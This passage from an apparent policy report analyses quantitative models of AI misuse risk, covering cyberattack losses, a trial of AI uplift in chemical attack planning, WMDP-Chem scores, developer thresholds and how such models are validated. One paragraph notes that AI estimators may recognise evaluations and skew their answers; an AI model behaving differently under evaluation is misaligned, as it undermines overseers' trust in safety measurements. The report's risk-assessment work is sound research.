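The absence of such a worm is only weak evidence that the risk is small. If the chance were 2% a year, the chance of seeing none in 17 years would still be 71%. A 2% annual chance of losing $100 billion would add $2 billion a year to expected losses, about three times the historical average. A model based only on past losses would leave out most of this risk.

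Ordinary cybercrime shows a milder version of the same pattern. In the American survey, about 1% of people lost money to bank or card fraud, but those losses made up $38 of the $49 average loss. Three times as many people paid for goods that never arrived, which added less than $4. The British survey has a similar weakness because it obtained cost data from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees. Some British firms employ over 100,000 people, so including just one of them in the sample could greatly change the average.

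Some disasters have no historical losses to average. A July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, making it about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

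Insurers already have to estimate losses from events with little or no precedent. For years, the US government has required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposed in August that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

If every insurer had to price the same scenario, the government could compare their answers and ask about the differences. Insurers also have claims records that academic researchers rarely see. But their answers would cover only the damage part of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, and someone would still have to estimate the scenario's probability. Insured losses also leave out uninsured victims and harm that policies exclude, so they would usually understate the cost to society.

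Cyber insurance premiums are a poor substitute for such an exercise. They depend partly on competition between insurers and on how well customers protect themselves, so a fall in premiums does not show that insurers expect less crime. *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) reports figures from the insurance broker Lockton showing that average premiums fell by about 11% in 2025 even as incidents became more frequent. The ratings agency Moody's warned in September 2026 that AI was shortening the time attacks take. Rosanes argues that the misuse cases Anthropic published that month are evidence of falling costs for attackers, which insurers will have to take into account.

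Some insurers may be avoiding AI risks altogether. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build a stronger insurance market for AI. It focuses mainly on businesses that want to adopt AI, rather than on victims of AI-enabled attacks. But insurers that exclude AI-related losses from their policies will also receive fewer claims for them, which would leave modellers with less data.

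### Whether to subtract defenders' gains

Both main cyber models leave out what defenders gain from AI, but Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. Suppose attacks cost $400 billion a year and attackers' use of AI would raise this to $480 billion. Defenders then spend $30 billion on AI tools that reduce the losses to $420 billion. The gross increase is $80 billion and the net increase is $50 billion, made up of $20 billion in extra losses and $30 billion in extra defence. An analyst who ignored the cost of the tools would put the net increase at only $20 billion and understate the harm from AI.

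A comparison of ways to release a model should use the net losses under each policy, including defenders' gains, because a restriction that hinders attackers may also hinder the people fixing software. Subtracting every defensive benefit from the harm of an open release would overstate the case for releasing the model to everyone if vetted defenders could get most of the same benefit through restricted access.

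The answer also depends on the period considered. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to increase the risk from worms in the short term, because it can speed up both attacks and the writing of fixes but does less to get users to install those fixes. They find the longer-term effect ambiguous. They also suggest that developers setting capability thresholds consider costs over about 6 to 12 months, since open-weight models soon catch up and reduce the effect of any one company's safeguards. A calculation that stopped at six months would miss much of the benefit of developers using AI to check new software before release.

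An advantage for attackers does not always lead to more attacks. Halstead and Righetti give the example of AI that makes worms cheaper relative to the cost of defending against them, but only for leading states, which rarely want to release one. If the same AI helps software companies fix serious flaws, the overall risk from worms could fall.

A net total can also hide who bears the losses. Large firms and rich countries do most of the world's security spending, and Lukosiute and colleagues warn that small businesses, hospitals and poorer countries may gain less from AI defences. If large firms saved $30 billion and small ones lost an extra $30 billion, the net change would be zero even though the small firms were worse off. Dollar totals also give little weight to losses in poor countries. Most of the computers infected by NotPetya were in Ukraine, but the country's finance minister put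 its losses at about $560 million, out of an estimated $10 billion worldwide.

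## Modelling and testing chemical misuse

Chemical attacks offer no baseline comparable to that of cybercrime, where an analyst can start from hundreds of billions of dollars in annual losses and ask how much AI adds. Chemical attacks are rare, harm people before they cost money, and require physical work that a chatbot cannot do for the attacker.

### A chain with few attempts

The basic equation still holds if casualties replace dollars, but its terms behave differently. The ransomware groups in SaferAI's small-firm model each make about 200 attempts a year and can still profit if most of them fail. Someone planning a chemical attack may get only one chance, because a failure can injure the attacker or alert the police. Profit is also a poor guide to how many people will try. People attempt mass murder for varied and sometimes unknown reasons, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

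*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as a linear risk, in which a person deliberately uses a capable AI model and harm follows directly. This risk can be described in four broad stages.

| Stage | What a modeller has to estimate | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | How many people would try in a year | Records of known plots |
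| Planning | How many could produce a sound plan, with and without AI | Trials in which experts rate volunteers' plans |
| Practical execution | How many could carry out their plan without failing or being caught | Very little, since nobody can ethically test it |
| Consequence | How many people an attack would kill or injure | A small number of past attacks |

The best figures on past plots come from a database of incidents involving non-state attackers. In 214 of the 387 chemical plots where the attackers apparently meant to release something harmful, about 55%, they did so. Eleven plots, about 3%, caused 100 or more casualties. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5% through chance alone. The database also misses undiscovered plots. People who gave up early probably left little trace, so both percentages are likely to be higher than the rates among everyone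 who starts planning an attack.

About 95% of the attacks that went ahead caused fewer than 100 casualties. A risk model that counted every release as a mass-casualty event would therefore overestimate the number of such events about 20-fold.

### A trial of attack planning

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on AI and chemical planning. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested an unnamed frontier model before its release. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable participants across the four fields, including 137 in chemistry.

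The chemistry participants had passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not completed a degree in it. Gupta and colleagues reasoned that people with no training could not act on technical instructions and that people with more training might not need AI, so they excluded both groups. This design suits the question most developers ask, whether a model creates new attackers, but it does not show whether AI would make an existing expert more likely to succeed.

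| Group | Chemistry participants | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | Wrote a plan using internet search | Revised the plan using AI |
| B | 47 | Wrote a plan using internet search | Did not take part |
| C | 45 | Wrote a plan using AI | Did not take part |

Everyone in the chemistry groups worked from the same fictional scenario, in which a lone attacker with limited resources aims to cause at least 100 casualties.

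The design separates two kinds of help. "Generative uplift" is help in creating a plan from scratch, which the researchers measured by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B. "Revisionist uplift" is help in improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing group A's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans. The distinction matters because someone with no idea where to begin needs a first draft, while someone who already has a plan may need its mistakes pointed out.

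However, the measure of revisionist uplift has a weakness, which is that nobody revised a plan without AI. Group A had four more hours as well as a new tool, and most people can improve a draft with more time. A fourth group that revised its plans using only internet search would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

### How experts scored the plans

At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan, without knowing whether its author had used AI. The 12 technical experts for chemistry had a relevant doctorate, were well advanced towards one, or had specific weapons expertise. The operational experts had studied terrorism or organised crime, or had worked against them in the armed forces, intelligence or policing. If two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 or more percentage points on a probability, the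 researchers brought in another expert.

For each stage of a plan, the technical experts rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The operational experts rated how likely the authorities were to stop the plot and how likely the attacker was to manage the non-scientific work. Both panels then estimated the chances that the whole plan would lead to a release and that it would cause mass casualties. They judged each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, as SaferAI's experts did for ransomware.

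### The chemical results

Gupta and colleagues count a model as providing uplift only if it crosses every one of their capability thresholds. In chemistry, it did not.

| Criterion | Threshold | Chemical result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | A statistically significant gain, worth at least 10% of a measure's range, in both creating and revising plans | No technical uplift; some operational gains in revised plans | No |
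| Expert-level instruction | At least 10% of rated material matches an experienced teacher with a doctorate | 69% | Yes |
| Technical instruction | AI gives some in more than 70% of cases | 97.8% | Yes |
| Reliability: release | Average chance of at least 55% | 11% | No |
| Reliability: mass casualties | Average chance of at least 3% | 11% | Yes |

A gain of 10% of the range is one point on the 11-point scales and 10 percentage points on the probability scales. Only the radiological part of the study crossed the threshold for material uplift, and that result is not evidence about chemistry.

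The most useful finding, from comparing the first two rows, is that the quality of a model's answers was a poor guide to how much it helped. Experts rated most of the AI's chemical instruction as good as a specialist teacher's, but the people who received it did not write technically better plans than people with a search engine. The search engine may have led to much the same information, or the participants may not have known how to use what the AI told them.

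The criterion for technical instruction is very easy to meet. A conversation meets it if a response contains at least one instructional word, such as "steps", and one scientific word, such as "gram", so a bread recipe might qualify.

AI helped more with the operational side of revised plans, where the gains approached the threshold for material uplift. The operational experts gave revised plans a 28% chance of leading to a release, compared with 17% for plans that people had written with AI from the start. But people had spent ten hours on the revised plans and only six on the others. The technical experts gave the two groups almost the same chance, at 11% and 12%. Gupta and colleagues rated finding out why the operational scores rose as a low-to-medium priority.

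A threshold that requires gains in both creating and revising plans reduces the risk of a false alarm when researchers compare many measures at once. But it is questionable for safety because an attacker needs only one kind of help. A model that greatly improved existing plans but was useless for creating new ones would not cross the threshold.

The mass-casualty result is weak evidence of danger. For both release and mass casualties, the researchers used the lower of the two panels' averages, which was the technical experts' 11%. Those figures imply that nearly every release would cause at least 100 casualties, but only about 5% of releases in the database did. A proportion above 5% is reasonable because many past attackers may have had smaller aims than the fictional one, but a proportion close to 100% is hard to believe. The reliability criterion also involves no comparison with plans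 written without AI, so meeting it cannot show that AI raised the risk.

The study found no material uplift, but it could easily have missed a modest effect because it had 45 people in one group and 92 in the other and used a strict correction for multiple comparisons. It also tested only one model, and a more capable one could give a different result.

### From a written plan to a real attack

Nobody carried out any of these plans, so nobody can check the experts' probability forecasts. Gupta and colleagues regard this limit as unavoidable. They also told the technical experts not to mark down brief notes when fairly sure that the author could have supplied the detail with more time. This is fair to volunteers with limited time, but it may credit some of them with knowledge they did not have.

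A better plan shows that AI can help someone find and organise information, and perhaps notice what is missing. A better plan could also lead to more attempts, if people who would have given up at the start decide to continue. But it doesn't show that they could obtain what the plan requires, do unfamiliar practical work safely, recover when something goes wrong or avoid attention for months.

A risk model can overestimate the effect of AI by assuming that people who need AI to write a sound plan are as able to carry it out as people who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 would-be attackers can write a sound plan without AI, and that two of those 10 could carry it out. AI then gives another 10 people a sound plan. If the second group were as able as the first, the number of people who could carry out a plan would double to four. But the first 10 probably wrote sound plans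 because they were skilled, so the second 10 are probably less able to carry theirs out. If each of them had only a 1 in 50 chance of being able to do so, the expected number would rise from 2 to 2.2.

Some evidence from biology suggests that AI helps novices more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues summarise two 2026 studies. In *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without it. *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* tested 153 novices in a laboratory and found no significant uplift on its main measure, though AI gave a modest benefit at intermediate steps.

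An average score can also hide a critical error. A plan that is 90% correct may have no chance of working, because an error at one stage can make the whole plan fail. In an Anthropic trial of planning for biological attacks, participants using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

These are reasons to give planning trials less weight, but not all of them suggest that the risk is lower. A real attacker could keep asking an AI model for help during the practical work, and a trial lasting one or two days can't measure the effect of that help. Anthropic says it is hard to estimate from its own test results how much a model would help with a project lasting months, partly because experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing.

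### Multiple-choice tests of chemical knowledge

Planning trials are expensive, so developers often rely on a cheaper test, WMDP-Chem. This chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical threats. It excludes information judged too sensitive to publish.

The AI company Reflection used the test on Beam, its first model with downloadable weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 62.4%. Random guessing would score 25%, and the models in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. The evaluators recorded which of the four answer letters Beam assigned the highest probability, rather than asking it to write an answer. Beam therefore could not reason through a question or refuse it, so the score does not measure its full problem-solving ability or its safeguards.

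Reflection's report acknowledges that WMDP-Chem tests knowledge and does not show whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation or could combine its knowledge in a multi-step task. A higher score "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability". The trial by Gupta and colleagues supports that caution, since even expert-level instruction did not produce technically better plans.

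The test may also have stopped tracking progress in AI. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick, a model from 2025, scored 76.5%. Reflection's best result, for the far more recent GLM-5.3, was 78.2%. The two sets of results may have come from different methods, and the margin of error on 408 questions is more than four percentage points either way. Still, AI improved much more between the two models than a gap of less than two points would suggest.

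Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's chemical risk as "Limited", the same rating it gave for biology. For biology, it had several specialised tests and a trial with 20 people, but the chemistry section reports no human trial. Reflection also cites an outside evaluation, the practical barriers to an attack and the availability of comparable models. Comparing a model with those already available is relevant to the marginal risk of one release, but it can hide growth in the total risk as the baseline moves.

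Shanghai AI Lab was more hesitant in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). After testing 18 models, it could not rule out that most of them had reached an early-warning level for biological and chemical risk. It said any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling.

### Developers' chemical thresholds

Developers usually put chemical and biological weapons under one threshold. In OpenAI's legal framework, a model reaches the middle of three tiers if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats of either kind, compared with the tools of 2021. The top tier covers models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also covers models that complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, but has no equivalent criterion for chemical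 threats.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is similar. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, a model crosses it if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic revised its separate threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

These thresholds can't be compared directly with the chemical trial because the baselines differ. Gupta and colleagues measured help beyond today's internet search, OpenAI measures help beyond the tools available in 2021, and Reflection compared Beam with other open-weight models, so the same AI model could pass one of these tests and fail another.

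OpenAI and Anthropic prioritise biology over chemistry because its worst outcomes are more severe. Anthropic adds that an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic total, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. This argument is reasonable for a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, but much weaker under California's SB 53, where the legal definition of catastrophe starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense and deals with legal definitions in separate documents.

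Because of this priority, companies publish little about chemistry even when a threshold includes it. Anthropic's February 2026 report includes a table of evidence on its models' "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", but every test in it with a stated subject concerns biology. The programme that pays outsiders to find ways around the relevant safeguards also uses eight biological questions. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of which dealt wholly or mainly with biology.

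By August 2026, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed its threshold for significant help with chemical or biological weapons, Webull reports. Under its policy, the company must then keep protections such as automatic filters, access controls and security against theft, whatever its competitors do, as GovAI explains. Letting biological evidence trigger chemical safeguards is a cautious way to handle missing data, but it does not estimate chemical risk.

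### The nearest published model

No public model appears to estimate the expected casualties or dollar losses from chemical uplift. SaferAI's nine quantitative models all concern cyberattacks. Gupta and colleagues stop at expert ratings of plans, and Reflection stops at test scores and a qualitative judgement. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of CBRN harm, but its framework gives no figures. Governments may have classified models. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) lists better ways to assess these risks among research priorities.

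The closest published example is about biology. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled the chance that an individual or a group of up to five people would deliberately start an epidemic. His model for GovAI has six parameters:

- The number of people at each level of training.
- The share who could do the necessary laboratory work.
- The effect of the chance of being caught or stopped.
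- The share who would try in a given year.
- The chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic.
- The number of deaths if it did.

Righetti then supposed that AI had crossed two thresholds, enabling an additional 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and helping people write attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. He estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% in the annual chance of an epidemic and from 2,000 to 8,000 in expected deaths a year. All the ranges were very wide, and Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI ran from about 1,000 to 305,000.

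Some of this structure would suit chemistry, especially the separation of ability from willingness. Several assumptions would not:

- **Harm that spreads by itself.** An epidemic can grow far beyond the original attack, and Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if one takes hold. Chemical harm does not pass from person to person in this way. It depends much more on the scale of the attack, so a chemical model would need to estimate how AI affects scale.
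- **One success as the main event.** Righetti could concentrate on whether an epidemic happens at all. If chemical attacks would have to be repeated to cause a catastrophe, a model must also cover how many attacks someone could make before being stopped.
- **The number of capable people.** His estimates of who could do the work, and how far AI would increase their number, are specific to virology. No published trial provides the same figures for practical chemical work.
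- **The record of attempts.** Righetti had to draw on comparisons with other fields because the event has no precedent. Chemical attacks have a longer record, which could support better estimates of intent and consequence, with the gaps already described.

Righetti's model also gives reason to doubt trials that test only novices. He estimated that AI would raise the share of trained laboratory biologists able to do the work from 20% to 40%. The chemical trial excluded trained chemists, so it could not show whether AI helps them in a similar way.

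### Converting casualties into dollars

To compare a chemical risk with a cyber risk, an analyst has to put both in the same unit. Righetti treats 12,000 additional expected deaths a year as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death. Economists often use such figures, known as the value of a statistical life. They reflect what people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, not the price of any particular person's life.

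The choice of estimate can decide whether a risk crosses a threshold. Righetti concludes that his scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he puts at $100 billion. At the same value per death, the reviewers' median increase of 6,000 deaths would come to about $50 billion, below that threshold. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in either.

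Legal and company thresholds imply other values. SB 53 sets its limits at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, which implies $20 million per casualty. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's limits of 100 deaths or $1 billion, which imply $10 million per death. These limits may not be meant as exchange rates. At $8.3 million per death, it would take about 120 deaths to reach $1 billion, so a chemical attack would usually cross the limit on people harmed first.

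Casualties also include people who survive, so the 100 casualties in the chemical trial could involve far fewer than 100 deaths. An attack that injured 90 people and killed 10 would count as a mass-casualty event in the trial but fall well below xAI's limit on deaths. Valuing only the 10 deaths would give $83 million and leave out treatment, lasting injuries, clean-up and disruption to everyone else. The economic figures in Anthropic's discussion of chemical and biological attacks don't cover these losses, because they come from pandemics. A chemical risk model should report deaths and injuries separately before converting either into dollars, and state the dollar values it uses so that readers can substitute their own.

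## How far the models can be validated

A risk model can produce a figure in dollars or deaths without giving anyone much reason to believe it. Four separate tests help to decide how far to trust one:

- **Calculation.** Does the result follow from the inputs?
- **Inputs.** Do experts find the individual estimates plausible?
- **Agreement.** Do different methods give similar results?
- **Prediction.** Do later events match what the model predicted?

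A model can pass the first three checks and still fail the last, because experts who share a mistaken belief will approve inputs based on it and may then reach the same wrong total by another method.

| Test | SaferAI's nine cyber models | GovAI's worm model |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Mixed: the small-firm baseline multiplies out correctly, but mismatched ranges distort some results | Passed a limited check: changing the type of probability curve typically moved median losses by less than 20% |
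| Inputs | Partly passed: one expert reviewed each baseline, and nine experts estimated uplift for one model | Mixed: outside respondents gave their own inputs, but disagreed widely about attackers' willingness |
| Agreement | Failed for total uplift: human and AI estimates differed more than tenfold in places | Passed for proportional increases, failed for total dollar losses |
| Prediction | Not yet faced | Not yet faced for the added risk; the forecast of when AI would reach the dangerous level looks too late |

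Other models have been tested less. Reviewers of Righetti's bioterrorism model supplied their own estimates, but no epidemic of the kind it describes has occurred, so its output cannot be compared with a real event. The Bayesian network from Berkeley has not yet produced a risk estimate to test.

Publishing the workings makes the calculation much easier to check. Halstead and Righetti released their code and data, so readers can rerun the simulation with other assumptions. Readers can also find mistakes, such as the one in GovAI's estimate of the cost of replacing computers.

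### AI-generated estimates against human ones

SaferAI can compare human and AI estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. To produce the AI estimates, Murray and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, each describing a cybersecurity specialist with different skills. They prompted it to break each benchmark task into steps, judge how hard the steps were, and reason about how an AI model that could do them would affect the attack.

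For probabilities, the AI estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, the AI estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound, which helps to explain why the two estimates of total uplift sometimes differed more than tenfold. If the AI's figures for actors, attempts and damage were each 54% below the human ones, its total would be about a tenth of theirs even if every probability matched.

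The close match between the human experts' probabilities and the AI's is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both started from the same baseline values and probabilities have little room to rise. Comparing their estimates of quantities is a harder test of whether the AI reasons as the experts do.

The five personas disagreed with one another less than the nine people did. Murray and colleagues suspect the personas may have been too similar, though the agreement could be genuine. The people also became less certain of their estimates as the imagined AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen such systems. The uncertainty in the AI-generated estimates followed no clear pattern.

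Nobody knows which set of estimates is closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues think the AI totals may be systematically too low, which would affect the eight scenarios that have no human estimates of uplift. But one human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

Researchers can at least test AI estimators on large numbers of questions whose answers are already known. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested panels of simulated experts on three cybersecurity benchmarks and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between their estimates and the known results. The estimates improved as the panels received more evidence. This is encouraging, but a high correlation doesn't rule out a large error in scale. An estimator that always gave a tenth of the right figure would have a correlation of 1. Estimating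 benchmark results is also very different from estimating how many gangs will take up ransomware.

The uplift estimates are also partly circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced them, and its own Cybench score defined the best AI of October 2025 in SaferAI's models, so it was partly estimating its own danger. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may become better at recognising when they are part of an evaluation, which could bias their answers. They don't think this rules out AI estimators, since human experts are scarce, but they want human oversight and more testing against known answers. Policymakers may also be slower to trust an AI's estimate than a human expert's, even when the AI is as accurate.

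### Why two risks fell below the baseline

At the AI level of October 2025, SaferAI's estimated losses from ransomware against large firms and from espionage by the most capable states were below the baseline. One reason given in the AI estimator's explanations is that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. In the espionage model, all four main factors fell. Because the factors are multiplied, a 10% fall in each would reduce the total by 34%.

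This kind of friction can't easily explain a lasting fall. A state that found AI unhelpful could stop using it, and according to the estimator's own explanations, such a capable attacker would probably limit the problem.

Murray and colleagues also blame how they obtained the estimates. Their baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of very high values that raised the average. The AI estimator received these ranges but often returned narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the average even when it predicted that AI would make little difference.

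For example, a best guess of 10 groups with a range of 1 to 40 has a mean of 13.5 under the PERT formula. If the estimator keeps the best guess but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the mean drops by 26%, to 10. If the means of all three quantities in the model dropped by this much, estimated losses would fall by 59% even if AI had no effect on attackers.

The same thing happened to individual factors in other scenarios, including data theft and denial of service, but increases in other factors generally outweighed it. The totals for those scenarios may therefore also be too low, and the count of scenarios with higher losses, seven out of nine, depends partly on the shape of the ranges. A simple check would be to ask the estimator about an AI system that gives attackers no help. Any difference from the baseline would come from the procedure, and the modellers could correct for it.

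### Calibration and review

If experts are well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges they give with 80% confidence will contain the true value. Nobody can measure this for SaferAI's nine experts, because the true values are unknown.

Murray and colleagues found that the experts differed widely in how far they allowed for disagreement with the group, but this comparison does not show whether their answers were correct. Including some questions with known answers would test that more directly. GovAI's superforecasters had already done well on questions of that kind, but in geopolitical tournaments. The workshop participants left open whether such skill carries over to technical questions about AI and cyberattacks.

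Only one outside expert reviewed each baseline, and only one reviewed all the AI-generated uplift values. The modellers usually accepted the changes that the baseline reviewers suggested. Even a reviewer who can spot falsified probabilities may miss a wrong but plausible figure, because people who start from a finished model tend to stay close to its numbers. Murray and colleagues suggest asking several experts to build their own models and then reconcile them, which would reduce this anchoring but cost more.

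### Independent factors and fixed defences

SaferAI's simulation treats the factors as independent, except that each run takes its factors from one expert and ties them to the same benchmark scores. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 3. If they are independent, their product averages 4 and has a 25% chance of being 9. If they always rise and fall together, the average is 5 and the chance of 9 is 50%. In that case, assuming independence would halve the estimated chance of the worst result.

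In GovAI's model, the same assumption of independence raises the estimate instead of lowering it. If two independent classes of attacker have a 10% and a 20% chance of launching a worm in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 28%, but it would be 20% if the 10% class attacked only in years when the other class did too.

Modelling these connections takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors have 10 possible pairings and ten factors have 45. SaferAI's experts estimated ten factors for small-firm ransomware, and to model the connections they would also have had to judge many of those 45 pairings. The extra guesses could add more uncertainty than they removed.

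SaferAI's models also hold defences fixed. Murray and colleagues justify this by citing work which suggests that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders, and they say the models could include defenders' responses later. For now, the assumption makes the models harder to refute, because flat losses after AI improves could mean either that the estimated uplift was wrong or that companies improved their security enough to offset it.

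### When the same people supply both estimates

In GovAI's study, Halstead and Righetti converted respondents' direct forecasts of a $10 billion worm attack into expected losses, assuming that such an attack would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Without further AI progress, expected losses were $2.4 billion a year based on the experts' forecasts and $990 million based on the superforecasters', roughly in line with past losses.

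Both conversions imply an average of about $20 billion per attack. At that cost, the respondents' forecasts with the hypothetical AI capability correspond to increases of about $5.8 billion and $2 billion a year. Both are within the risk model's estimated increase of $1–10 billion.

This agreement shows that the model's simple formula, which leaves out a lot, probably didn't distort what respondents believed. It is much weaker evidence that their beliefs were correct. Both sets of answers came from the same small pool of people, who had read the same 16-page summary, and both calculations used damage figures chosen by Halstead and Righetti. If the summary had made hackers seem more willing to release worms than they are, both results would be too high. Averaging many people's answers wouldn't reduce this error, because averaging only reduces errors that differ from person to person.

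Disagreement between estimates can be more informative. The same people also directly estimated total worm losses without further AI progress. Those estimates, which Halstead and Righetti distrust, were about six and ten times the losses implied by the probabilities these people gave for a very large attack. If the largest attacks cause most of the damage, at least one set of answers is probably wrong.

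Comparing models built by separate groups from different evidence would provide a stronger test. Participants in the 2026 workshop favoured using several models, and thought the models could agree on what matters for a decision even if they disagreed about total losses. For example, two models' estimates of annual losses might differ tenfold, but both might show that one safeguard prevents more harm than another. Weather forecasters also use several models, and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI misuse models have no such record yet, so weighting them would require another expert judgement.

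### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

According to the report's summary, the median expert in GovAI's survey expected AI to reach the dangerous level of assistance with worms in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative, meaning that the predicted dates are probably too late.

They changed their view because of Claude Mythos. It produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. Anthropic also reported powerful exploits for other software, though none met all of GovAI's criteria for an elite exploit. One needed no action by the user and gave extensive control, but it worked only on software with too few users to qualify.

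The forecasts have not strictly failed, because GovAI's dangerous level concerns what moderately skilled hackers can do with a freely downloadable model, while Anthropic's results came from expert teams with large budgets and a restricted model. Downloadable models are now only months behind on cyber tests, so the difference in access may not last long.

An error about timing doesn't refute the estimate of how much damage the capability would cause, because respondents answered that question separately. But it is a reason to treat the estimate with caution, since the same people made both judgements. The estimate can also go out of date, because it was for 2026, and defences and the attackers' other tools will have changed by the time anyone can test it.

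### What a comparison with later losses would require

SaferAI has not yet compared its risk models with incident data. A fair comparison would need a prediction written down in advance and narrow enough to be proved wrong. SaferAI's AI-generated range for small-firm ransomware losses is too wide for that, because it runs from 90% below the baseline to 16 times the baseline.

The data would also have to match the scenario. National totals for ransomware cover victims of every size and many ways into a network, while SaferAI's model covers one kind of criminal group, one size of firm and one way in. To check the probability of success, researchers would need to count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal little about their failures and that victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations. Damage figures also vary widely between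 sources, so whether a model passes might depend on which dataset it is tested against.

Even with good data, researchers would have to separate AI's effect on losses from the effects of changes in reporting and defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reported losses rise by 80%, from $100 million to $180 million a year, while the share of losses that victims report rises from 40% to 60%. True losses have then risen by only 20%, from $250 million to $300 million. Suppose also that better security would have cut true losses to $187.5 million if attackers had not used AI. Attackers' use of AI has then made losses 60% higher than they would otherwise have been.

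| Comparison | Earlier losses, or losses without AI | Later losses | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses | $100 million | $180 million | 80% rise |
| True losses | $250 million | $300 million | 20% rise |
| True losses against a world without AI | $187.5 million | $300 million | 60% rise due to AI |

Repeated surveys could help correct for changes in reporting, but estimating what would have happened without AI is harder. Researchers might compare attacks that AI should make much easier with attacks that it should barely affect, before and after the release of a capable downloadable model. Changes in reporting rules or general security would affect both groups, so a difference that appeared only after the release would be evidence that AI caused it. But the comparison would fail if the two groups already had different trends, or if criminals moved from one kind of attack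 to the other.

Records of AI use would also help validate the models. Developers can see some misuse in their logs, but they can't see what people do with models run on their own computers. Jackson and colleagues think that once few attackers work without AI, experiments with recruited participants may be the only way to measure uplift.

Even good records would not be enough to validate forecasts of rare disasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a $10 billion worm without further AI progress at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 5%. Ten years without such an attack would favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Assuming the hypothetical AI capability, their forecasts were 41% and 15%, and three years without an attack would favour the lower figure by three to one. The forecasts about dangerous AI would therefore be easier to test than the baseline forecasts,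 provided that the risk stayed constant.

Some researchers have tried to write predictions that a single event could test. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, sets out nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack enabled by AI might happen, whether cyber, biological or chemical. Publishing them in advance prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the facts.

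The predictions are about how an attack would happen, so they test a part of a risk model other than its annual loss. If they proved right, modellers would have more reason to trust similar assumptions about attackers and access, but would still not know how often to expect such attacks. Even if one attack settled all nine predictions, it would be a small sample. The predictions may remain untested if no attack happens, and investigators could disagree about whether AI had made enough difference to an attack for it to count.

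### Testing, updating and disclosing the models

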